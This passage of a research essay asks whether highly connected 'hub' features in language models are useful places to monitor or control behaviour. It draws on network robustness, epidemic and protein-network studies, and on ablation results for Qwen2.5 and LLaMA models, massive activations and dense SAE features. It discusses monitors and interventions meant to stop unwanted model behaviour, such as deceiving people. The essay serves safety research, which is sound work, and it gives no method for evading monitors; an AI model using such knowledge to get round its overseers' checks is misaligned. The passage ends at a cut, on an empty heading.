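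Some of the damage from attacking a network's hubs comes from the number of links this removes. *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks* (Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume, 2009) simulated attacks that removed the most connected nodes first from networks of 100,000 nodes. Networks with a power-law exponent of 2.5 broke up after losing 3.8% of their nodes, compared with 19% for Poisson networks with the same average number of links. But both had lost about 60% of their links by then. When links were removed at random, the power-law networks broke up only after losing 90% of them, so the hubs' links mattered more than average ones, though by less than the node counts suggest. A fair test of hub features would compare ablating them with ablating a larger number of ordinary features that have the same total connection strength.

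Attackers do not need a perfect list of hubs, which is encouraging because the ranking of features depends so much on the method. According to *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, giving attackers a one-in-five chance of knowing each of the top 1% of hubs lowers the breaking point of one scale-free network from 100% to about 25%. But in *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks*, an attack on a 6,470-node model of the internet became drastically less efficient when it missed only the biggest hub, which had 1,458 links.

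### Vaccinating hubs

The same $\kappa$ determines how easily an infection spreads. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002), in *Immunization of complex networks*, study a model in which infected people pass a disease along each link at a rate $\lambda$, measured relative to the rate of recovery, and can catch it again afterwards. The disease dies out if $\lambda$ is below $1/\kappa$. Vaccinating a random fraction $g$ of people reduces the effective rate to $\lambda(1 - g)$, so eradication requires

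$$g_c = 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda \kappa}$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, vaccinating 20% of people at random would be enough in the Poisson network with a mean of four links, but it would take 84% in the networks with a $\kappa$ of 25. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also ran simulations at this rate on a network with hubs, grown the same way as Albert and colleagues' network. In their model, random vaccination of a large enough network of this kind fails unless it covers everyone, whereas vaccinating about the most connected 16% was enough. These results come from theory and simulation.

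The advantage of vaccinating hubs depends on hubs being unusually infectious as well as unusually exposed. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* finds that vaccinating hubs slows an epidemic much less if all infected people are equally infectious, however many contacts they have. A feature with many weak connections may be similar, because its total influence could be no greater than that of a feature with a few strong ones.

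Vaccination is also more selective than ablation. A vaccinated nurse stops spreading the disease but keeps treating patients, whereas an ablated feature stops contributing to everything that uses it. To get the benefits of vaccination, a developer would need to block only the unwanted signal passing through a hub and leave the hub's other uses intact.

### Watching hubs for an early warning

Hubs have also worked as sensors in a real epidemic. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, followed influenza at Harvard College in the autumn of 2009. Mapping everyone's friendships would have been difficult, so they chose 319 students at random, asked them to name friends, and monitored 425 of the students named. If $\mu$ is the average number of friends and $\sigma^2$ the variance, a friend of a random person has on average

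$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} = \frac{\langle k^2 \rangle}{\langle k \rangle} = \kappa$$

friends. People whom others name as friends therefore tend to be better connected than people chosen at random.

The epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the named friends than in the random group when measured by diagnoses at the university's health service, but only 3.2 days earlier when measured by symptoms that students reported themselves. Christakis and Fowler could have detected the difference on day 16, 46 days before the estimated peak, using only the diagnoses available at the time. Only about 8% of the students received a diagnosis, so the 13.9-day estimate is based on roughly 60 cases.

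Being named as a friend by other students predicted early infection. Each additional naming shifted the curve of diagnosed cases 5.7 days earlier, while the number of friends a student named had no such effect. This fits the idea that a good sensor needs incoming connections more than outgoing ones, but it is a weak test because students could name at most three friends and most named three.

A student's position in the network also affected only the timing of the warning. Someone still had to examine the student or ask about symptoms to tell influenza from a cold. A monitor on a language model likewise has to distinguish kinds of content, and the influenza study gives no reason to think that a hub's activation would do this better than another feature's.

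### Hub proteins and cell death

Protein networks are more relevant to control, because biologists can delete a gene and see whether the cell survives. In 2001, Jeong and colleagues found that highly connected proteins in a yeast network were three times as likely as proteins with few partners to be essential, meaning the yeast could not survive or reproduce without them. They suggested that hubs are essential because these proteins hold the network together.

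He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose a small fraction $\alpha$ of interactions are essential, and losing one kills the cell. Suppose also that a protein has a probability $\beta$ of being essential for some unrelated reason. A protein with $k$ partners is then essential with probability

$$P_E = 1 - (1 - \beta)(1 - \alpha)^k$$

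To estimate $\alpha$, He and Zhang counted 807 interactions between pairs of essential proteins in a network of 4,126 proteins and 7,356 interactions. When they rewired the network at random 10,000 times, keeping each protein's number of partners, the average was 593. The difference is 2.9% of all interactions. With this value for $\alpha$ and 12.6% for $\beta$, the formula gives a 15% chance of being essential for a protein with one partner and 35% for a protein with ten, close to the observed proportions. On this account, a hub is more likely to be essential because it has more interactions, any of which might be essential, and its position in the network is irrelevant. A developer who took the same view of features would look for the few connections that matter and use fan-out only as a rough guide to where they might be.

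*Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential* (Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues, 2008) tested both explanations on six yeast networks. Deleting essential proteins did no more damage to a network's connectivity than deleting the same number of nonessential proteins with similar numbers of partners, which counts against Jeong and colleagues' explanation. The lottery explanation implies that if two proteins don't interact, whether one is essential doesn't depend on whether the other is. But noninteracting proteins that shared partners tended to be either both essential or both nonessential, so Zotenko and colleagues rejected that explanation too.

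They argue instead that whether a protein is essential depends on whether it belongs to certain groups, in which many proteins work closely together on a function the cell needs. Proteins in these groups have many partners because the groups are dense. Outside these groups, only 13 to 35% of hubs were essential, depending on the network, not much above the average for all proteins. *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules* (Song and Singh, 2013) also supports the idea that being essential is a property of groups.

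The association between hubs and essential proteins is common but not universal. It was weak in one of the six networks, which came from a single type of experiment. *Exploiting gene deletion fitness effects in yeast to understand the modular architecture of protein complexes* found that proteins belonging to many complexes were no more likely to be essential than others, although they generally have more partners. But *Genomic Identification and Functional Characterization of Essential Genes in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2018) reports that essential proteins in worms tend to have more partners. Some of the association may also arise because biologists study essential proteins more often and so find more of their partners.

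Even if hubs are essential because they are hubs, this supports only part of the chokepoint view. Deleting a hub has a large effect, but the death of the cell is an extreme case of collateral damage. Albert and colleagues mention drug design as a use for such vulnerabilities, and an antibiotic is meant to kill the whole bacterium. But a developer who wants to stop a language model from deceiving people needs the rest of the model to keep working. Zheng and colleagues found that zeroing hub neurons reduced accuracy, which suggests that removing hubs could damage abilities the developer wants to keep.

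### Better measures than the number of connections

The number of links a node has is often not the best guide to its importance, even for breaking up a network or spreading something through it. Zotenko and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of two cliques, groups in which every node links to every other. One clique has 50 nodes and the other has 10. A single link joins them, and so does an extra node that sits between them. Each node in the larger clique has at least 49 links, but removing most of those nodes would leave the two groups connected. Removing the extra node and the node at either end of the joining link would separate them. In the real protein networks, removing nodes with high betweenness was at least as disruptive as removing those with the most links, and much more disruptive in the densest network.

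Kitsak and colleagues showed in 2010 that the people who spread an infection furthest are often those in the network's core, rather than those with the most contacts. The core is what remains after repeatedly removing poorly connected nodes. Christakis and Fowler found that betweenness and a similar measure of core membership both predicted who caught influenza early, even after they controlled for the number of friendships. In 2015, Morone and Makse looked for the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks up a network, and found that it includes many nodes with few connections.

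The internet is a poor example of a network with hubs at its centre. Doyle and colleagues argued in 2005 that its most highly connected routers sit near the edge, where they gather traffic from many users, while the core routers have fewer but faster links. Losing one of the hubs would cut off its own users but leave the core intact. Magnien and colleagues also found that two maps of the internet behaved very differently when parts of them were removed, and they warn that the way researchers collect such maps gives a partial and biased picture, which is also a risk with feature graphs.

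Betweenness misses the Texas step in the Dallas example, so a better measure of position might not find better places to intervene in a language model.

### From these networks to feature graphs

The counting argument behind $\kappa$ carries over. A random edge is more likely to start at a hub than at any given ordinary feature, so a later feature's inputs come disproportionately from hubs. The effect is mild in Geneformer. If its fan-outs are roughly log-normal, the feature at the start of a random edge has about 500 outgoing edges on average, compared with 343 for a feature chosen at random.

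The formulas for the breaking point assume random wiring, which is a poor assumption for a trained model. *Network Robustness Revisited* (Gross and Barth, 2022) points out that an organised network can easily have an average of 100 onward links and no large connected cluster. One example is a set of separate 102-node cliques, where each node has 101 links but none of them leaves its clique. Training could produce similar groups of features, with many connections inside each group and few between them. The features that joined the groups would then matter more than the hubs inside them.

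Most of these results also ignore the direction of links, counting two nodes as connected if any chain of links joins them. By that standard, two features in the same layer that both feed into a third are connected, even though neither can affect the other. Testing whether a hub is a chokepoint would require checking whether paths still run forward from the relevant inputs to the relevant output after the hub is removed.

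The edges in a feature graph also differ in strength and sign. In the simplest network models, a node stays in the main cluster as long as one of its links leads there. A feature in a later layer instead adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the total is high enough, so losing one strong input can silence it even if hundreds of weak ones remain. Removing an inhibitory input can switch a feature on. This has no equivalent in the theory of network breakdown, where removing a node can only take routes away. It could be common in feature graphs, since Kendiukhov classed most connections in two single-cell models as inhibitory.

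The biggest difference is in what counts as success. An attack on the internet succeeds if the network falls apart, and a vaccination campaign succeeds if the disease stops spreading. A developer who wants a model to stop giving instructions for making a weapon needs to remove that behaviour while keeping the model useful, and disconnecting the feature graph would probably leave the model unable to do anything. The best place to intervene might be a feature with only three connections, all to that behaviour. Deleting it would leave nearly every other feature as well connected as before, so it would rank near the bottom on a measure of connectivity.

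## The view that hubs are generic

A model's hubs may be parts that every task needs. If so, damaging a hub stops all of the model's behaviours along with the one a developer is worried about, and the hub's activation reveals little about what the model is doing. The main evidence for this view comes from Zheng and colleagues, who searched for hubs in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and switched them off.

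### Hub neurons in Qwen2.5

Zheng and colleagues built graphs of correlated activity, a method from brain research. They ran texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens through a model and recorded the value $h_{ik}$ of each neuron $i$ in a layer at each token $k$. The connection between two neurons is the Pearson correlation of their values across the text:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k (h_{ik}-\bar h_i)(h_{jk}-\bar h_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{ik}-\bar h_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{jk}-\bar h_j)^2}}$$

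These neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, which has 896 coordinates in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Zeroing one therefore erases everything that all the earlier layers have written to that coordinate, not just the output of a single unit.

For the two smallest models, Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs over a large collection of texts and picked the 50 neurons with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of the 50 were also hubs in the graph of every individual text. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar small set of recurring hubs in models that process images as well as text. Disturbing these hubs changed the models' output.

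Zheng and colleagues then set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero at every token and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. Zeroing the hubs lowered it by 45.4% to 69.8%, with larger drops in larger models.

Larger models may only appear to depend more on their hubs, because the scores that Qwen (2024) published for the same models suggest a simpler explanation. The table shows how much accuracy would remain if the drops are percentages of the original score, and how much would remain if they are percentage points.

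| Model size (parameters) | Published MMLU score | Reported drop | Remaining, if relative | Remaining, if points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 47.5 | 45.4 | 25.9 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 60.9 | 57.5 | 25.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 billion | 65.6 | 61.6 | 25.2 | 4.0 |
| 7 billion | 74.2 | 66.6 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| 14 billion | 79.7 | 69.8 | 24.1 | 9.9 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. If the drops are relative, all five models end up within a percentage point of that, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Another experiment in the paper also suggests that the drops are relative. Removing the least connected quarter of the neurons from the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy by 11.73% and left it a little above 51%. The model would have started at about 58% if that drop was relative, but at about 63% if it was in percentage points, which is higher than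 the published score. Zheng and colleagues may have run the test somewhat differently from Qwen, so these figures are approximate.

The drops therefore grow with size because larger models started with higher scores. Every model fell to the level of guessing, so the experiment can't show whether larger models rely more on hubs. It also can't show which ability was lost, because a model that can no longer recall chemistry and a model that can no longer read the question would both score 25%.

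### From generic hubs to monitoring and control

Zeroing the hubs would probably stop a model from writing malicious software, but it would also damage the model's other abilities, so it is not a way to control a single behaviour.

The argument about monitoring is weaker. Neurons that are hubs both when the model reads a poem and when it reads instructions for making a bomb could still help to tell the two apart, because their activations may differ. A hub's activation has to vary, since a neuron with a constant value has no defined correlation with anything. Zheng and colleagues did not report how much the hubs' activations alone reveal about a text, so their result doesn't rule out a useful monitor.

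They did find the pattern of correlations informative. They trained probes to predict how well a model would predict a given text. For GPT-2, a linear probe on the neurons' activations explained 40% of the variation, and one on the correlations explained 85%. The correlations were also better for estimating the release year of artworks, telling true answers from false ones, and identifying which of ten academic subjects a question belonged to.

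This is much stronger evidence for the whole pattern than for the hubs. A layer of GPT-2 has 768 neurons, so the first probe had 768 inputs and the second had 768 × 768, or about 590,000. Since most of the hubs are the same on every text, a list of them would give a probe almost no information. The average graphs for any two of the ten subjects had a correlation above 0.9, so the information about the subject must lie in small differences from a common pattern, and hubs could contribute to those differences. When Zheng and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of connections, which may well include many of the hubs' connections, the probe still explained over 60% of the variation in how well the models predicted text. But a correlation has to be computed over many tokens, and a monitor that reads a hub gets only one number at a time.

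The paper also describes a neuron whose effects are far from generic. In layer 12 of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, holding neuron 894 at a fixed value changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and engineering as in the social sciences. Zheng and colleagues found it by testing neurons one at a time, so some of its apparent selectivity may be luck, and they don't say whether it is a hub. Still, the result shows that changing a single coordinate of the residual stream need not affect everything equally.

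### Activations that act as constants

A few values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest and hardly change from text to text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a value massive if it is above 100 and at least roughly a thousand times the median. When LLaMA2-7B reads a short sentence, at most four of the about 40,000 values in a middle layer's output are massive. They always appear in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

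Sun and colleagues set these values to zero in the layer where they first appear. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, became infinite, and its average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set each value to its average over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94%, compared with 68.95% for the intact model. So the model needs these values to work, but holding them constant barely affects its performance.

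The values seem to act as built-in constants for attention. In later layers, attention heads concentrate on the tokens that have them, which adds a nearly fixed amount to the heads' output. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with explicit constants in its attention layers, the model did not develop massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes massive activations as implicit parameters of the model.

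Massive activations are the best example of a generic part, because removing them breaks everything the model does, while their values reveal almost nothing. They also show that a part can be a chokepoint without being useful for monitoring or selective control. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate in the input to one MLP layer determines whether a token develops massive activations. When that coordinate's value is extreme enough, the layer's output is approximately a mixture of a few columns of its output matrix, and those columns have the shape of a massive activation. A developer could block massive activations at that coordinate, but this would only remove constants the model needs for every task.

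Massive activations could also create hubs in Zheng and colleagues' graphs, because their correlations include the first token. Suppose two coordinates vary independently, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, over 1,000 tokens, except that both equal 100 on the first token. That token alone adds $100^2/1000 = 10$ to the covariance and 10 to each variance, so the correlation is about

$$\frac{10}{1 + 10} \approx 0.91$$

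Without the first token, it would be near zero. Any group of coordinates that take unusual values on the first token would therefore appear tightly connected on every text, whatever its topic. Recomputing the graphs without the first token would show how many hubs arise this way.

Outlier dimensions are a related but separate phenomenon: coordinates with fairly large values on many tokens, whereas massive activations occur on very few. Using an existing definition, which requires values above 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and on more than 6% of tokens, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these had massive activations. It is odd that individual coordinates stand out, since each layer could read and write in any direction. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) supports the view that this comes from the optimizer,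 the algorithm that updates the weights during training, and not from the architecture.

Hubs are probably not just the coordinates with the largest values, because zeroing the hubs did more damage in every model than zeroing the most active neurons. The two groups may still overlap.

### Small groups of neurons that disable a model

Several studies have looked for the parts of a model whose removal does the most damage. Yu and colleagues reported in 2025 that deleting a single number in the output matrix of an MLP layer, called a super weight, can severely damage a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed this for two OLMo models. But in two other models, deleting the largest weights had no effect, so size alone does not identify a super weight.

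Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons in 21 models. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed neurons in rank order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 neurons, most of them outputs of MLP layers near the beginning or end of the model. The method found the same neurons for any text of more than ten tokens, in five languages, and after fine-tuning.

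Zeroing three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,000. (The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a model of this size, but its results show that increase in Gemma-7B.) Three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks. They did worse than guessing on the multiple-choice ones because they no longer produced readable answers. For example, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a row of backslashes when asked for the capital of France.

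The damage came almost entirely from removing the neurons together. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 18 to 1.6 million, while zeroing any three raised it to at most 25. Fan-out counts based on single ablations could therefore miss the parts a model depends on most.

Qin and colleagues argue that their critical neurons are not merely outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors but not massive activations, which would also persist when the precision changed. A better test is to replace the neurons' values with their averages and see whether the model recovers.

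In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on what they call keystone neurons, which were among the most active in their part of the model on each of four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual problems. They found 90 in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.0072% of its neurons. Zeroing these 90 reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero, while zeroing 90 random neurons barely changed most of the scores. Replacing the keystone neurons' activations with an average, or with their values at the first generated token, also reduced every score to zero.

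So keystone neurons aren't constants, even though their activations vary relatively little from token to token. The model needs that variation, which weakens the argument that a part active on every input can't be informative. But the variation may not concern anything a developer would want to monitor. It could reflect something as general as the overall scale of the signal. Ji and colleagues also disturbed the model much more than Sun, Chen and colleagues did, because they held whole neurons at one value throughout the answer instead of replacing a few values at particular tokens.

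Ji and colleagues also provide evidence that generic parts can be useful for control. When they fine-tuned only the weights of the keystone neurons, models improved more at mathematics and at a safety task than they did with full fine-tuning, and kept more of their other abilities. A part that every task uses can therefore be a good place to change one ability, provided that training finds the right adjustment. Training the part is very different from switching it off or turning it up while the model runs. When they multiplied all the keystone neurons' outputs by the same factor, performance dropped steeply after a fairly small change in either direction.

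### Mistaking outliers for a functional network

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn against concluding that neurons handle language just because damaging them harms a model's language. They studied whether models use separate circuits for the form of language, such as grammar, and for what people do with it, such as reasoning and recalling facts.

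Hanna and colleagues question, among other work, a 2024 study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a model's equivalent of the brain's language network. AlKhamissi's group selected the neurons whose activations differed most between real sentences and lists of non-words, and found that zeroing them harmed the model's performance. But some outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so their activations are likely to differ greatly between almost any two kinds of input, and zeroing them would damage almost any ability. Hanna and colleagues conclude that outliers could explain the results even if the model has no language network.

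They also object to zeroing in general. Activations are seldom exactly zero, so zeroing can put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and performance may fall as much for this reason as because the part is important. The same objection applies to Zheng and colleagues' finding that zeroing random neurons does little harm. Random neurons may normally be close to zero and hubs far from it, in which case zeroing would change the random neurons less. Replacing each hub's activation with its average would separate the two explanations, as it did for massive activations.

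Hanna and colleagues' own method avoids the problem by comparing pairs of inputs, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They replace a part's activation on one input with its activation on the other, and estimate the effect of each connection from the difference:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{u,v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_{v_{\text{in}}} m$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of part $u$ on the two inputs, and the gradient measures how much the task score $m$ depends on the input to part $v$. A part with the same output on both inputs gets a score of zero, however much the model needs it. Across ten tasks in five models, the circuits found this way had a median overlap of 11% of their combined connections. This low overlap is compatible with the view that all tasks share the same parts, because the method filters out any shared part that doesn't distinguish the two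 inputs. This filtering is an advantage for a developer because what remains is specific to the task.

### Features that are active on many tokens

Most SAE features are active on only a small share of tokens, but some are active on more than a tenth. Researchers call these dense features and have often suspected they are errors in the SAE's training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B by removing the directions of the dense features from the model's activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of ordinary features, dense features reappeared, so the model itself seems to contain directions that it often uses. Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions along a single line.

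Many dense features carry general information that almost any text requires. Some track the current token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or document. Others, in the early layers, separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in". In the last layer, about 20% of dense features raise or lower the scores of large groups of possible next tokens that begin with the same letter. Another 40% point partly along directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Removing some of these changed how certain the model's predictions were, mostly through the step that rescales the residual stream.

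A few dense features in the middle layers do carry specific content, but the content changes from text to text. One pair of opposite features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues steered the model with 11 such pairs and had another model judge which of the two features each result resembled. It rated 2 to 5% of the results unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53 to 80% when given examples from other texts. These features may work like a temporary label for the current topic. If so, they are informative, but a monitor with a fixed threshold couldn't use them to detect a particular topic.

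Fewer than half of the dense features fit any of these descriptions, and features that aren't dense can also have general content. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes many SAE features as "boring" because they track syntax or particular words. When a model gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, but an SAE trained on the average activation over the whole answer had a top feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles. To show that being a hub makes a feature generic, researchers would need to find that hubs are more generic than features with fewer connections.

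Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did not measure fan-out, so it is unclear whether dense features are usually hubs. There is some reason to expect that they are, since a feature that tracks position could be useful to very many later features. Among the features that promote tokens by their first letters, those with broader effects are also active more often. One that promotes tokens starting with "C" is active on 14% of tokens, compared with 0.6% for one that promotes those starting with "Cu".

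But the number of dense features rises in the last two layers, where few or no later features remain for them to influence. The first-letter features are dense only in the last layer, so they connect to no later features, even though each affects many possible next tokens. Being active often is therefore different from having many connections. A study of how closely the two correlate would have to avoid measures such as TWERA that favour frequent features. It could instead ablate each feature only on tokens where it is active and compare the average effect per token.

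## The view that destinations matter more than numbers

According to the third view of hubs, a developer should consider where a feature's connections lead before counting them. An argument from control theory supports this view, but the argument applies only partly to language models. In May 2026, three researchers at Anthropic tested a version of the idea on language models.

### A hub with a hundred leaves

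In 2011, Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks*, asked how many nodes an outside controller must act on to have full control of a network. They assumed linear dynamics:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bu$$

Here $x$ holds the states of the $N$ nodes, $A$ holds the strengths of the links between them, $u$ holds the controller's signals, and $B$ specifies which nodes receive each signal. The network is controllable if the signals can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Researchers seldom know the exact strengths in $A$, so Liu and colleagues looked for structural controllability, which means the network is controllable for almost any nonzero strengths.

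The answer depends on a matching, a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. If the largest possible matching has $|M^*|$ links, the number of nodes that need their own signal is

$$N_D = \max(N - |M^*|,\ 1)$$

These driver nodes are the ones that no link in the matching points to. Roughly, a node can pass independent control on to only one of its targets, however many it has.

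Suppose one hub feeds 100 leaves. Every link starts at the hub, so a matching can contain only one of them. With 101 nodes, the controller needs 100 separate signals, one for the hub and one for each of any 99 leaves. To see why the hub isn't enough, let $h$ be its state and let leaf $i$ change at the rate $a_i h$. For any two leaves,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a_j x_i - a_i x_j\right) = a_j a_i h - a_i a_j h = 0$$

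The controller cannot change the quantity in brackets by acting on the hub. If both leaves start at zero, they always move in the ratio $a_i : a_j$. For example, if the leaf for refusing harmful requests has a weight of 2 and the leaf for apologising has a weight of 1, raising refusal by 10 also raises apologising by 5.

*Control Centrality and Hierarchical Structure in Complex Networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2012) defines a node's control centrality as the number of dimensions of the network's state that the node can control on its own. The hub of a star has a control centrality of 2, however many leaves it has. In any network without loops, a node's control centrality equals the number of nodes on the longest path that starts at it. Feature graphs have no loops within a single run of the model, so a feature in layer 5 of Geneformer could have a control centrality of at most 13, one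 for each layer from 5 to 17, whether it had ten connections or two thousand.

In real networks, the share of driver nodes ranged from 1% in a manufacturing company's staff network to 97% in a network of yeast genes. The drivers had about as many links as the average node or significantly fewer, although Liu and colleagues had expected hubs to be essential for control. According to *Controlling network dynamics*, a 2020 review, a node with more incoming links is less likely to be a driver, while its outgoing links make no difference. Fan-out counts outgoing links, so the theory gives no reason to choose or avoid features with a high fan-out.

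### Objections to the linear theory

A developer needs far less than full control, and can set any single leaf of the star through the hub. *Target Control of Directed Networks based on Network Flow Problems* (2018) describes how one driver can control a smaller set of targets if its paths to them all have different lengths. But a developer who wants to avoid side effects also has to keep the other 99 leaves where they are. Those leaves then become targets too, and all the paths in a star have the same length, so the developer would need 99 further signals to cancel the hub's unwanted effects.

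A second objection is that the linear model above assumes a node's state stays constant without input. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, point out that the state of most real nodes decays over time. They add a term $-p_i x_i$ for each node, which acts as a link from the node to itself. These self-links form a matching that covers every node, so a single signal is enough to control any network. In the star, if the leaves decay at different rates, a controller could control each leaf separately by timing its inputs to the hub. Cowan and colleagues consider the conclusion that one signal is enough mathematically correct but unreasonable in practice, and take it as a reason to doubt the whole approach.

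A developer can't gain more control by timing changes to a hub feature within a single run, because a transformer computes each feature only once at each token position. A simpler form of the star argument therefore still holds. If the rest of the input is fixed, setting the hub to $h$ gives each later feature some value $f_i(h)$. As $h$ varies, the values of the 100 later features trace a single curve in 100-dimensional space, and the developer can reach only the points on that curve, even if the functions are very nonlinear. Nonlinearity can help a little, since a small push might activate one later feature while the others stay below their thresholds.

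Nonlinear dynamics can also reverse the ranking of nodes. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, simulated communities of plants and pollinators that had collapsed. They held one pollinator species at a fixed abundance, gradually increased the benefit the species gave each other, and recorded how soon the community recovered. Pollinators with more partners generally brought recovery sooner, but linear theory ranked those with few partners higher. The two rankings were negatively correlated in most of the 43 communities. In part of a yeast gene network, several genes that could not restore the system appeared in more than 80% of the smallest sets of drivers.

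This counts in favour of hubs. But the goal was to revive a whole community, so a broad effect was an advantage, whereas a developer usually wants a narrow one.

In *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016) require only that the controller be able to bring a network to any of the long-term states it could settle into by itself. To do this, the controller must control every node without incoming links and enough other nodes to interrupt every loop. If one source feeds three nodes, controlling the source is then enough. Gene networks require control of 1 to 18% of their nodes, instead of 75 to 96% under the linear theory. A feature graph has no loops within a run, so the rule would require control of only its inputs. Whoever writes the prompt already has that control, but the developer of a public chatbot doesn't write the users' prompts.

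The most useful lesson of control theory for language models is that being able to influence many features doesn't mean being able to change one of them separately.

### Two features for "green"

Researchers usually describe a feature by the passages that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it directly promotes. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner of Anthropic noticed that features with nearly identical descriptions can have different effects. They asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two cross-layer transcoder features active on the prompt looked alike. Both were in the middle layers, responded to the word "green" in similar passages of computer code, and promoted tokens for "green". Inhibiting one changed the model's answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect.

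Goel and colleagues then listed the later features each one influences, ranked by TWERA, which adjusts virtual weights for how often and how strongly two features are active together. The first feature influenced features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as one that predicts the next digits of a code. The second influenced features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model say "green".

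This suggested that the first feature would matter for a different question. When they asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The feature therefore affected the behaviour its connections led to, but someone who had tried only the question about grass would have wrongly concluded that it was weak or redundant.

The example doesn't fully separate where a feature's connections lead from how many it has, because the second feature's connections were also more varied. But no one could have predicted from a count alone that the first feature would change the hex code.

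### Ten groups of lookalikes

To test the method more generally, Goel and colleagues collected 10 groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. One group came from a question about the colour of a sapphire. Its three features seemed to represent colour in general, the red, green and blue used in screen colours, and the name "blue". Only inhibiting the third changed the answer, from blue to red.

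They asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, to rank the candidates in each group from most to least likely to have the effect. It ranked each group several times, with the right answer appearing twice in each position in the list, so that the order of presentation would not favour any candidate. If the right feature came in place $r$ out of $n$, its normalised rank was

$$\frac{r - 1}{n - 1}$$

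A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each candidate | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Activating passages | 0.457 |
| Activating passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than promoted tokens did, but the improvement was modest. In a group of four, a score of 0.457 means the right feature ranked 2.4 on average, and 0.355 means it ranked 2.1. Guessing would give an average rank of 2.5. The starting score was bound to be poor because Goel and colleagues had chosen groups whose usual descriptions were hard to tell apart.

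Ten groups is also a very small sample. Repeating the rankings reduces the noise from the model's answers but adds no new groups. If the right feature had moved from last place to first in one group, the average would have fallen by about 0.1, more than the whole gain from adding downstream features to the activating passages. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and a larger sample could easily give a different figure.

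The study tests whether it helps to know which features are downstream, but not how many there are, because Opus never received a feature's fan-out separately. A fairer comparison would give one ranker only the number and total strength of each candidate's connections, and another only a fixed number of each candidate's strongest destinations. If the first ranker did no better than chance and the second did well, the case that destinations matter more would be much stronger.

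### A feature for desperation

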